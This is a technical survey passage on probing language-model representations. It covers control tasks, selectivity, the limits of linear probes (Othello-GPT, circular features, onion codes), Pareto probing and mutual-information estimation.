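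Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether a representation encodes grammar or the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because they define probing as measuring mutual information, and by that definition the most accurate probe is always the best one. They apply the same reasoning to the misjudged plurals, arguing that the MLP is less likely to mislead because it makes fewer errors overall. The two probes' accuracies, 97.3% and 97.2%, are so close that this comparison is weak evidence for either side.

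Control functions, a proposed alternative to control tasks, remove information from the representation instead of randomising the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argued that if both methods use cross-entropy, they have very similar errors as estimates of how much information a representation adds, so they should favour similar probes. The experiments support this only weakly. In three languages, selectivity in its original form, measured in accuracy, had a rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.16 with the control-function criterion, measured in cross-entropy. But selectivity measured in accuracy correlated no better with selectivity measured in cross-entropy (0.06 to 0.13). The choice between accuracy and cross-entropy therefore seems to matter at least as much as the type of control when selecting a probe.

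### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that control accuracy does not measure the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's statement that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself" suggests that it does. Li and colleagues compared two ordinary probes on GPT-2, an early transformer, with a method that has no separate classifier. This method places 200 trainable vectors in front of the sentence and takes the tag from the model's next-token prediction. They applied all three methods to the pretrained model and to a copy with random weights.

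| Method | Pretrained: real tags | Pretrained: random tags | Random weights: real tags | Random weights: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| MLP probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The second and fourth columns differ by 13 to 67 points, so control accuracy doesn't depend only on the probe. The two ways of checking a probe also give conflicting results for prompting. On the network with random weights, prompting barely beat always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests it is the least able of the three methods to learn the task by itself. But its selectivity on the pretrained model was the lowest of the three, at 19.8, which suggests the opposite.

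Li and colleagues rely on the random-network result to conclude that prompting learns little on its own. But prompting learned three quarters of the arbitrary labels when it had a trained network, which the test on random weights could not have shown. The more natural conclusion is that control accuracy measures a probe and a representation together. It measures how well this probe can identify words from these vectors and attach labels to them. Hewitt and Liang relied on this when they compared selectivity across ELMo's layers. A difference in selectivity between two networks may therefore come from how easily a probe can identify words in each, and have little to do with grammar. Comparisons between probes also need care. Here the linear probe read only GPT-2's last layer, while the MLP read a weighted mixture of layers, so their selectivities differ for more than one reason.

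### Controls for positions in a text

In experiments on current language models, the label often belongs to a question, a step of reasoning or a whole text, and the probe may be able to memorise something other than words. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They took the representation of each token in the written reasoning and inserted it into a second run, where the same model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the representation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly, and "failed" otherwise. They trained linear probes to predict these labels for 25 tasks and two models, and always tested them on questions the probes had not seen.

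Representations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting a token's position rather than anything about the answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. The first gives all tokens at the same position the same random label, so the probe can succeed only by recognising positions. The second shuffles the real labels among tokens at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but randomises which questions succeed there.

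They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen recovering representation above a randomly chosen failed one, so chance is 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.836, the position-label controls 0.615 and the shuffled controls 0.552. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532. The real probe beat the shuffled control in all 50 combinations of task and model, although on one task, which asks for judgements about causes, Qwen's probe scored only 0.524 and beat the control by 0.042.

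So position explains little of the probes' success. Question difficulty might explain more. If nearly every representation from an easy question is labelled a success, a probe that detects easy questions will outperform both controls, because neither preserves each question's success rate. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) used a related control on small networks trained to track something as they read a sequence, such as the nesting depth of brackets. It gave each sequence all the labels from another sequence, in their original order, to preserve any pattern that depended on position. For brackets, guessing from position alone is 24.2% accurate. The control probes averaged between 24.2% and 24.3%, while probes trained on the true labels reached 100%.

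### When the test inputs are new

A word-level control task works because words recur between the training and test sets. If no word in the test set appeared in training, no probe can predict the random labels better than chance, however much it can memorise.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that control tasks do not apply to their experiment because memorisation was "structurally impossible". They probed language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, such as the two p's in "apple", using a linear probe without a bias. Each word appeared in only one of the training, development and test sets, so the test words were all new to the probe. Its accuracy was above 80% at most layers, even though the models were close to guessing when asked to count.

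They are right that the usual control would have been uninformative, but it doesn't follow that the probes read letter counts. Long words tend to contain more of any given letter, and words that share an ending share its letters, so a probe that detected length and a few common endings would also beat chance on new words. A control task would not detect this, but a baseline trained on word length and word endings would give some idea of how well those features alone predict letter counts.

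Some experiments have run the control anyway, and then subtracting its score does very little. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) drew a new random label for every token, so the control was at chance by construction. Between two points in one network, raw accuracy rose by 26.71 percentage points and selectivity by 26.70. The paper acknowledges that this control does not measure the probe's capacity. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, some probes predicted numerical properties of short word sequences, and no sequence appeared in both training and test data. These probes were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. The control scores were negative, so subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real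 probe's score.

A control on new inputs can still reveal when a probe succeeds by guessing common labels. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the answers to 12 simple tasks, such as naming an object's colour, in the representations of six models with seven to nine billion parameters. An MLP probe succeeded on an input if the right word was among its ten most probable. Nadaf also trained a control probe on shuffled answers, and counted the real probe's result as evidence only if it beat the control by at least 0.05.

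For object colours, the real probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on the six models, but the control probes scored between 0.88 and 0.99, so all six results failed the gate. The data contain only about eight colours, so a probe that lists the common ones every time will nearly always include the right one. Other results passed easily. For object categories, the probe on one version of Gemma 2 scored 0.94, while its control scored 0.17.

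The colour test allowed ten guesses among about eight possible answers, so a probe that decoded every object's colour could hardly have scored higher than one that decoded none. The test therefore could not detect colour information in the representations, yet Nadaf treats its result as evidence that no decoder in the study could recover colours from them. Scoring only the most probable answer would have been more useful. The sample is also very small. A fifth of the 85 objects makes 17 test objects, each in eight phrasings, so a single object can move the score by about 0.06, which is more than the gate's margin.

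### Designing a control for a new task

The experimenter first has to decide what the probe might be memorising. Suppose a probe uses a model's representation of an email to predict whether its writer is angry, and the same few hundred people wrote all the emails. Some people are angry more often than others, so the probe could learn to recognise writers. The control should then give each *writer* a random label and use it for all of that writer's emails, with "angry" as common as in the real data. Assigning random labels to individual emails or to words would not test for this shortcut.

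The same writers must appear in both the training and the test emails, or the control will score at chance. An experimenter with enough data can instead keep the test writers out of training. This removes the shortcut rather than measuring it, and is often the better experiment. In Nadaf's study, 591 probes fitted at least 95% of their training examples, and 426 of those scored below 10% on new inputs. Nadaf presents this as the kind of failure that control tasks were designed to detect, but testing on new inputs was enough to reveal it.

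The control probe should have the same architecture, training data and training time as the real one. One random assignment may be unusually easy or hard, especially if a few writers sent most of the emails, so it helps to use several; *Refit the Probe* used ten. Researchers should report both accuracies along with the difference. A selectivity of 10 points could come from accuracies of 97% and 87%, or from 60% and 50%, and in the first case the 100% ceiling may have limited the difference.

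Even a well-designed control tests only for the shortcut that the experimenter randomised. It is particularly weak at detecting a simple but wrong rule that fits the whole dataset. For instance, one of the lie-detection probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested failed when the true answer broke a formatting instruction. Shuffling the labels of its training data would probably have produced control accuracy near chance, and therefore high selectivity. But shuffling breaks the labels' link with instruction-following as well as with truth, so the control can't show which of the two the probe had found.

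## What can a linear probe miss?

A linear probe can also fail on a property that the representation contains. Suppose that x, a number in the representation, is distributed evenly between −2 and 2. An example is labeled "extreme" if x is above 1 or below −1, and "ordinary" otherwise. So x determines the label, and half the examples have each label. A linear probe that sees only x computes wx + b, so it can split the range of x at only one point. The best points, 1 and −1, each leave one group of extreme examples on the wrong side, which gives 75% accuracy. Training on cross-entropy does even worse. Any weight that helps with the high extremes hurts equally with the low ones, so training sets the weight to zero and the probe gives every example a probability of 50%.

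If the experimenter adds x² as a second input, the probe can divide the examples at x² = 1 and label them all correctly. A real representation has thousands of other numbers, and the network may already have computed something like x² in one of them. The linear probe fails only if no weighted sum of all the numbers separates the labels.

### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was given only the list of moves, not the board, and learned to predict a legal next move with an error rate of 0.01%.

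Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, while the best MLP probe got 1.7% wrong. MLP probes on an untrained copy of the network got more than 25% wrong, so the low error on the trained network didn't come simply from the probes computing the board from the moves. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did "not have a simple linear form".

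In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the current player, instead of black or white.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| MLP | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

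Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for both with the colours swapped. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when the current player is black and −1 when it is white. The disc's colour is m × t, with +1 for black. A positive value along a direction that represents m means a black disc on one move and a white disc on the next, so a linear probe for colour has the same problem as the threshold on x. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score about 76%, close to what the linear probe achieved.

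Nanda's blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* suggests that the MLP probe computed the exclusive-or of m and t itself. A linear probe trained only on one player's moves predicted colour almost perfectly, and it worked reasonably well on the other player's moves once its output was reversed. Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

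A linear probe may therefore fail because of the labels the experimenter chose. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", and give a second example, from physics. Gravity depends on the square of the distance between two objects, so a network that computes gravity might store the squared distance. We could call that a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

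Relabelling can also make the claim that networks represent properties linearly hard to refute, because an experimenter who can change the labels after every failure will often find something that a linear probe can read. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such a claim is testable only for a specified model, location in the network, definition of the property and dataset. Probe accuracy is not the only evidence for the Othello labels. They also follow from the symmetry of the rules, and they allowed Nanda and colleagues to control the network. When the researchers added a "mine" or "yours" direction to the representation, the predicted moves fit the altered board with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the representation unchanged.

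### Circles and waves

A property can also need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. If the days are numbered 1 to 7, a linear probe that predicts the number from a position in the circle's plane will do badly, because day 7 lies next to day 1.

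A linear probe that treats the days as seven separate classes does not have this problem. Write θ for the angle of a representation on the circle and θₖ for the angle of day k. The probe can give day k the score

cos(θ − θₖ) = cos θ cos θₖ + sin θ sin θₖ

This is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, and is highest for the correct day. Engels and colleagues agree that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane that a linear map can find. But no line in that plane separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. A linear probe could separate them only by using other dimensions.

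Engels and colleagues also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's representation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea and found little support for it. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation along the circle barely changed the model's predicted hour, but moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

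Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring behaves like seven separate states. The time of day varied mostly along another direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the ring. So a linear probe misses little in this case, because it can separate the seven clusters and might find the time of day along that other direction.

Number representations are a more serious problem for standard probes. Many language models represent a number partly through values that rise and fall in waves as the number increases. For example, a wave that repeats every ten numbers can identify the last digit. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) introduced a probe designed for this pattern, which decoded numbers almost perfectly from the input vectors of several open models. Earlier probes had greatly underestimated how accurate those vectors were. One model,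 OLMo 2 32B, did not follow the wave pattern. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) later found the pattern throughout the layers of six models, and treated the accuracy of its probes as a lower bound on what the representations contain.

By contrast, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) found that MLP probes were not clearly better than linear probes at predicting a number's value. This may be compatible with the earlier result, because the comparison used mean squared error. A probe that is slightly wrong about every number can have a low squared error and still get most of the last digits wrong. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested exact decoding with probes that place each digit on a circle. At the best layer of Mistral 7B, these probes decoded every held-out number correctly.

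### Information stored by size

Linear probes fail most clearly on recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and repeat them in order. The smallest networks represented a symbol with a vector that had the same direction at every position, and encoded the position in the vector's magnitude.

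Csordás and colleagues built a simplified version in which each symbol's vector is scaled to 0.4 times the scale of the one before. After reading the sequence, the memory is

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃ + …

The scales after the first add up to less than 0.67, so the first symbol dominates and a classifier can identify it. Subtracting x₁ leaves the second symbol as the largest, and so on. The researchers call this an "onion representation". A trained network takes each symbol it has just produced as its next input, which lets it remove that symbol from memory.

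Networks with 64 hidden units repeated the sequence correctly 97% of the time, but a linear probe recovered it from their memory with only 1% accuracy, and an MLP probe with 4%. A probe that identified and subtracted one symbol at a time reached 97%. An experimenter who tried only the first two probes would probably have concluded that the memory contained almost nothing. Adding a hidden layer to a probe is therefore not a reliable way to check for information that a linear probe has missed.

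It is unclear how common such codes are in large models. Nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations, too many for each to have an independent direction in 64 dimensions. Linear probes reached 99% accuracy on networks with 1,024 units, and 89% on 64-unit networks that did not receive their own output as input and so could not decode an onion representation. Csordás and colleagues point out that language models also have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions, but they did not look for onion representations in transformers.

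### Why linear probes work so often

The later layers of a transformer read a representation largely through linear maps. A neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of the representation's numbers. An attention head uses matrices to extract the information it moves between tokens, and the final layer uses a matrix to score the possible next tokens. Nanda and colleagues suggest that linear representations may arise because matrix multiplication can easily extract a different set of features for each neuron. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that transformers regularly rescale their representations, which may favour storing information in a vector's direction rather than its length.

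The next layer can use information that a linear probe misses, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. In the example at the start, one neuron could compute max(0, x) and another max(0, −x), and the sum of their outputs is the absolute value of x.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that linear structure is a necessary result of the transformer's architecture. They assume that each layer adds its output to the representation, that attention heads move information through linear maps, that the same weights apply at every position, and that a matrix U turns the final representation h into scores for the next token. They call a property "communicable" if it occurs in more than one context and a linear map can recover it. For the output layer, this means that some fixed weighted sum of the token scores, with weights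 φ, gives the property's value in every context:

φᵀUh = wᵀh, where w = Uᵀφ

Two contexts with the same value of the property must have the same value of wᵀh, so their representations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The vector w depends on the weights and not on the context, so Saurez and colleagues conclude that the information about the property must lie in a fixed subspace shared by all contexts.

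The proof is simple, but its conclusion follows largely from the definition of "communicable", which already assumes that a linear map can recover the property. The theorem therefore can't explain why properties become linearly readable. It also doesn't cover properties that the network uses only through nonlinear steps, such as the hidden neurons inside each layer.

They trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same representations reached only about 20%. In some training runs, the network still arranged its numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. A linear output layer with 95% accuracy would have been a successful linear probe, so the choice of output layer limits what the last layer's representations can look like. Lee and colleagues caution that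 earlier theoretical arguments for linear representations also apply only to the last layer, although researchers often cite them to support probing the middle layers.

A network can also store features linearly without making them easy to read linearly. If a representation has more feature directions than dimensions, the directions overlap, and a linear probe for one feature picks up some of the others. A nonlinear decoder can do better by using the fact that only a few features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features linearly from reading them linearly, and proves a gap between what linear and nonlinear decoders can achieve. Even with linear readout, though, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

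Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give a more specific account of when linear readout works. In "the actor will see the chef", "actor" fills the role of subject, "see" the role of verb and "chef" the role of object. Suppose the representation is a sum of products, each of a word's vector f and a role's vector r:

f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + f₃r₃ᵀ

Multiplying by a vector u chosen so that r₁ᵀu = 1 and r₂ᵀu = r₃ᵀu = 0 removes the other two terms and leaves f₁, the vector for the subject, "actor". Such a u exists whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to several models, including Qwen3-8B, and used it to calculate linear probes that performed about as well as trained ones. Their natural-language tests used only sentences with a fixed subject–verb–object pattern.

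The same account explains why linear probes fail on an onion representation. Its "roles" are single numbers (1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on), each a multiple of the others, so no u can keep one role and cancel the rest.

### Pareto probing

If neither linear probes nor MLPs are always the right choice, an experimenter can report results for a range of probes. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) trained many probes on each representation and plotted accuracy against complexity. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and the area under it (the "Pareto hypervolume") summarises how accurate probes of varying complexity are on that representation.

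The curve depends on how the experimenter measures complexity. For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues limited the rank of the weight matrix W or penalised its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. They also trained probes with up to five hidden layers and measured complexity by how accurately each type of probe could fit its training data after the labels were shuffled. This resembles a control task, but it shuffles labels among individual tokens rather than assigning one label to each word type, and it measures accuracy on the training data.

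One study compared BERT, an early transformer, with simpler representations in five languages. These included fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, and "one-hot" representations, which only identify the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, part-of-speech probes were more accurate on both of these than on BERT at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm.

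The one-hot comparison was not quite fair, because the one-hot word vectors were trained along with the probe, while BERT's and fastText's were fixed. The nuclear norm also depends on the scale of a representation, since vectors with numbers ten times larger need weights only a tenth as large. But limiting the rank, which does not depend on scale, showed a similar trend.

On part-of-speech tagging and on labelling the grammatical relation between two given words, simple probes did about as well as complex ones. The curves of accuracy against probe complexity were therefore nearly flat and could show little about what BERT adds. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the tasks. Looking up words in a dictionary made from the training data gave the correct part of speech 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the language, and the correct grammatical relation 58% to 68% of the time.

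They therefore tried a harder task, full dependency parsing, in which a probe has to find the parent of every word in a sentence. The table gives the Pareto hypervolume, with complexity measured using shuffled labels.

| Representation | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
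| Random vector for each word | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

BERT now had a clear lead in Basque, English and Finnish and a smaller one in Turkish, but it was slightly behind fastText in Marathi.

A Pareto curve can also reveal some of the information that linear probes miss. For black and white discs in Othello, accuracy would rise from about 75% to almost 99% as the probes became more complex, giving the experimenter a reason to look for another way of labelling the board. But for the 64-unit onion networks, the linear and MLP probes that Csordás and colleagues tried would both lie near the bottom of the plot, so the curve would not reveal that a different kind of probe could recover almost the whole sequence.

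## What follows if probing means measuring mutual information?

A more complex probe can find information that a simpler one misses, but even a complex probe may miss some. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues treated probing as estimating mutual information, which does not depend on any particular probe. They proved that, by this measure, BERT's representations carry exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence, provided that BERT never gives two different sentences the same representation.

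### Why the best probe wins

A probe's cross-entropy, CE, is the conditional entropy H(Y | R) plus the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities p and the probe's estimates q. To see why, average this identity over all examples:

−log₂ p(y | h) = −log₂ q(y | h) − log₂ [p(y | h) / q(y | h)]

The result is H(Y | R) = CE − KL, so

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R) = H(Y) − CE + KL ≥ H(Y) − CE

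The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative. A probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, which is too low by the KL divergence. H(Y) is the same for every probe, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the best estimate. If a linear probe leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about a tag and a deep MLP leaves 0.2, the representation must carry at least H(Y) − 0.2 bits of information about the tag. Pimentel and colleagues prefer the best-performing probe, however complex, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of layers.

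The cross-entropy must be measured on held-out examples. Accuracy can't replace it, because an underconfident probe can be 100% accurate and still give a loose bound on the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs on each representation and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on a separate validation set.

### The same information as the sentence

The data-processing inequality states that for any function f,

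I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

A frozen network is a function that turns a sentence S into a representation R. Anyone who has S can compute R, so R can't contain more information than S about a label Y, or I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; S).

Now suppose that the network is *injective*, meaning that different sentences always get different representations. Then some function g turns each representation back into its sentence, even if the only way to write g down is as an enormous lookup table. Applying the inequality to g gives

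I(Y; S) = I(Y; g(R)) ≤ I(Y; R)

Each quantity is at most as large as the other, so the representation carries exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does.

This proof holds whether or not the network has been trained. An injective network with random weights carries as much information about parts of speech as BERT, and so would a list that gave every sentence an arbitrary serial number. When Zhang and Bowman's probes had few examples to train on, they did far better on a trained LSTM than on an untrained one. Yet the mutual information was the same for both networks if each gave every sentence a different representation.

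Pimentel and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that the vector for each individual word is unique to its sentence and position. This is plausible for BERT, which reads a sentence in both directions. Most current language models are *causal*, so the vector for a word depends only on that word and the text before it. Such a model gives "Book" the same vector in "Book a flight" and "Book reviews are dull", although it is a verb in one and a noun in the other. For causal models, the theorem applies only to the text up to and including the word.

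### Do different texts get different representations?

Pimentel and colleagues defend the assumption that different sentences get different vectors (injectivity) with a counting argument, but it shows only that injectivity is possible. There are as many possible sentences as whole numbers, while the possible vectors form a larger, continuous infinity. If a network drew its vectors at random from a continuous distribution, two sentences would have zero probability of sharing one. But networks compute their vectors rather than drawing them at random, and a network that returned a vector of zeros for every sentence would have the same infinite space available.

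Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, gave a proof for causal transformers, though not for BERT. They treat the squared distance between two prompts' final representations, each taken at the prompt's last token, as a function of the network's weights. Because the network is built from smooth operations such as multiplication and exponentials, this function is "real-analytic", meaning that near any point a power series describes it exactly. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper.

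One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is therefore enough. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, weights that switch off every layer separate them, because the final representation is then just the last token's input vector plus a vector for its position. If they differ only in earlier tokens, one attention head can copy a differing token to the last position. So the weights that give the two prompts the same representation have no volume, and random initialisation has zero probability of picking them. This holds for all pairs of prompts at once, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many pairs. The probability stays zero during training by gradient descent, because each step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten a region that has volume into a set that has none.

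To test this, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token representations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model. They also wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs a prompt from its representations at one layer. It recovers one token at a time, trying candidates until the model produces a matching vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds. SipIt needs the model and that layer's vector at every position. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but the researchers left finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector to future work.

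The proof treats weights as real numbers with unlimited precision. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the possible weights on a computer form a finite grid, where the argument about volume no longer works. The theory also does not cover some common training methods, such as gradient clipping. Pimentel and colleagues had set aside the question of precision in a footnote.

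With finite precision, injectivity must fail for long enough texts. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so an arbitrary sequence takes about 17 bits per token. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible sequences than possible vectors. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a similar count to bound how many different outputs a model can produce from prompts of a given length. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, and real text needs far fewer bits per token because it is predictable, so the count doesn't show that any two real documents share a vector.

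Some short texts have nearly identical representations. Attention takes weighted averages, and adding one more "1" to a long row of them barely changes the average. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that repeating the last token of a sequence changes the final representation less and less as the sequence grows, if the influence of position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference between representations was near the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. Sequences of varied digits took longer to converge. These results are compatible with Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, which establishes that the distance between representations is not zero but gives no minimum for it.

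Rounding the representations can produce collisions. When von Strauss rounded the last-token vectors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits per number, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided, while none did at 8 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights rather than the representations.

The assumption is probably close enough to true for most probing experiments, whose sentences contain at most a few dozen varied words. A few collisions would barely change the mutual information, because a collision loses information about a property only if the colliding sentences differ in that property.

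### Control functions and the gain

If the total information is the same for every injective network, an experimenter might instead ask how much of it comes from context. Pimentel and colleagues introduced *control functions*, which deliberately remove information from a representation. Theirs identify the word that a BERT vector stands for and replace the vector with a fixed one for that word, which is either its fastText vector or a one-hot vector. The *gain* is the information that the control function c removes:

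gain = I(Y; R) − I(Y; c(R)) = H(Y | c(R)) − H(Y | R)

The data-processing inequality implies that the gain can't be negative. The gain equals the conditional mutual information I(Y; R | c(R)), which is the information about Y that the representation adds once the control vector is known.

Since the true conditional entropies are unknown, Pimentel and colleagues replaced each with the cross-entropy of the best probe they could train. They tested multilingual BERT on eleven languages. English part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.39, so BERT's estimated gain over fastText is 0.39 − 0.23 = 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the tags' entropy.

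The table gives the results in bits, with fastText as the control. The last column covers a second task, labelling the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, such as subject or object. Its percentages are shares of the entropy of the relation labels.

| Language | Tags: left given BERT | Tags: left given fastText | Tags: estimated gain | Relations: estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
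| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 (6.2%) |
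| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 (8.0%) |

Some gains differ by 0.01 from the difference between the columns because of rounding.

Six of the eleven gains for part-of-speech tags are negative, which is impossible for the true gain. The estimate can go below zero because each cross-entropy is too high by its own KL divergence:

estimated gain = true gain + KL(control probe) − KL(BERT probe)

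In Basque, the BERT probe's KL divergence must exceed the fastText probe's by at least 0.06 bits. The BERT vector identifies the word, and the word determines the fastText vector, so the BERT vector must carry at least as much information as the fastText vector. The BERT probe did not extract all of it, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to the limited training data.

The positive estimates have the same problem, although it is less obvious. For English, counting each word's tags in the annotated text suggests that about 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the tag remain given only the word. That figure is probably too low, because any word that occurs once looks unambiguous. The fastText probe's 0.39 bits is an upper limit, so the true value for the word alone is probably between 0.26 and 0.39 bits. The uncertainty that remains given BERT's representation is between 0 and 0.23 bits. The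 true gain could therefore be from about 0.03 to 0.39 bits, even before allowing for sampling error.

With one-hot vectors as the control, the estimated English gain is 0.41 bits, instead of 0.16 with fastText. Yet a fastText vector and a one-hot vector both identify the word and nothing else, so the true gain should be the same for both. The estimates differ because a one-hot vector gives a probe no help with words missing from the probe's training data, whereas fastText gives similar vectors to similar words.

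Pimentel and colleagues concluded that multilingual BERT seems to encode little more about syntax than a simple baseline. On part-of-speech tags, it beat fastText in only five languages, by at most 8.8% of the original uncertainty. It did better on grammatical relations, where it beat fastText in all eleven languages and the gain reached about 12% in English. These gains look small partly because they are percentages of the original uncertainty, most of which the baseline had already removed. For English relations, the BERT probe left 0.45 bits of uncertainty, less than half the 1.00 bit left by the fastText probe.

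### Why mutual information is hard to estimate

A probe can show that a representation carries at least a certain amount of information, but not that it carries no more. In a typical dataset, almost every vector occurs only once, so some function fits all the labels exactly, whatever they are. The data therefore can't rule out that the representation determines the label completely. McAllester and Stratos (2018) make the same point about entropy in general in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, where they argue that nobody can rule out that a much more capable model would predict the data far better than any existing one.

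Estimators that don't rely on a classifier work poorly on long vectors. One method divides the space of possible vectors into boxes and counts the examples in each. Cutting each of 4,096 dimensions in half makes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ boxes, nearly all of them empty. Another method uses the distances between neighbouring examples to estimate how densely they are packed. McAllester and Stratos cite an earlier result that the classic version of this method can need exponentially many samples.

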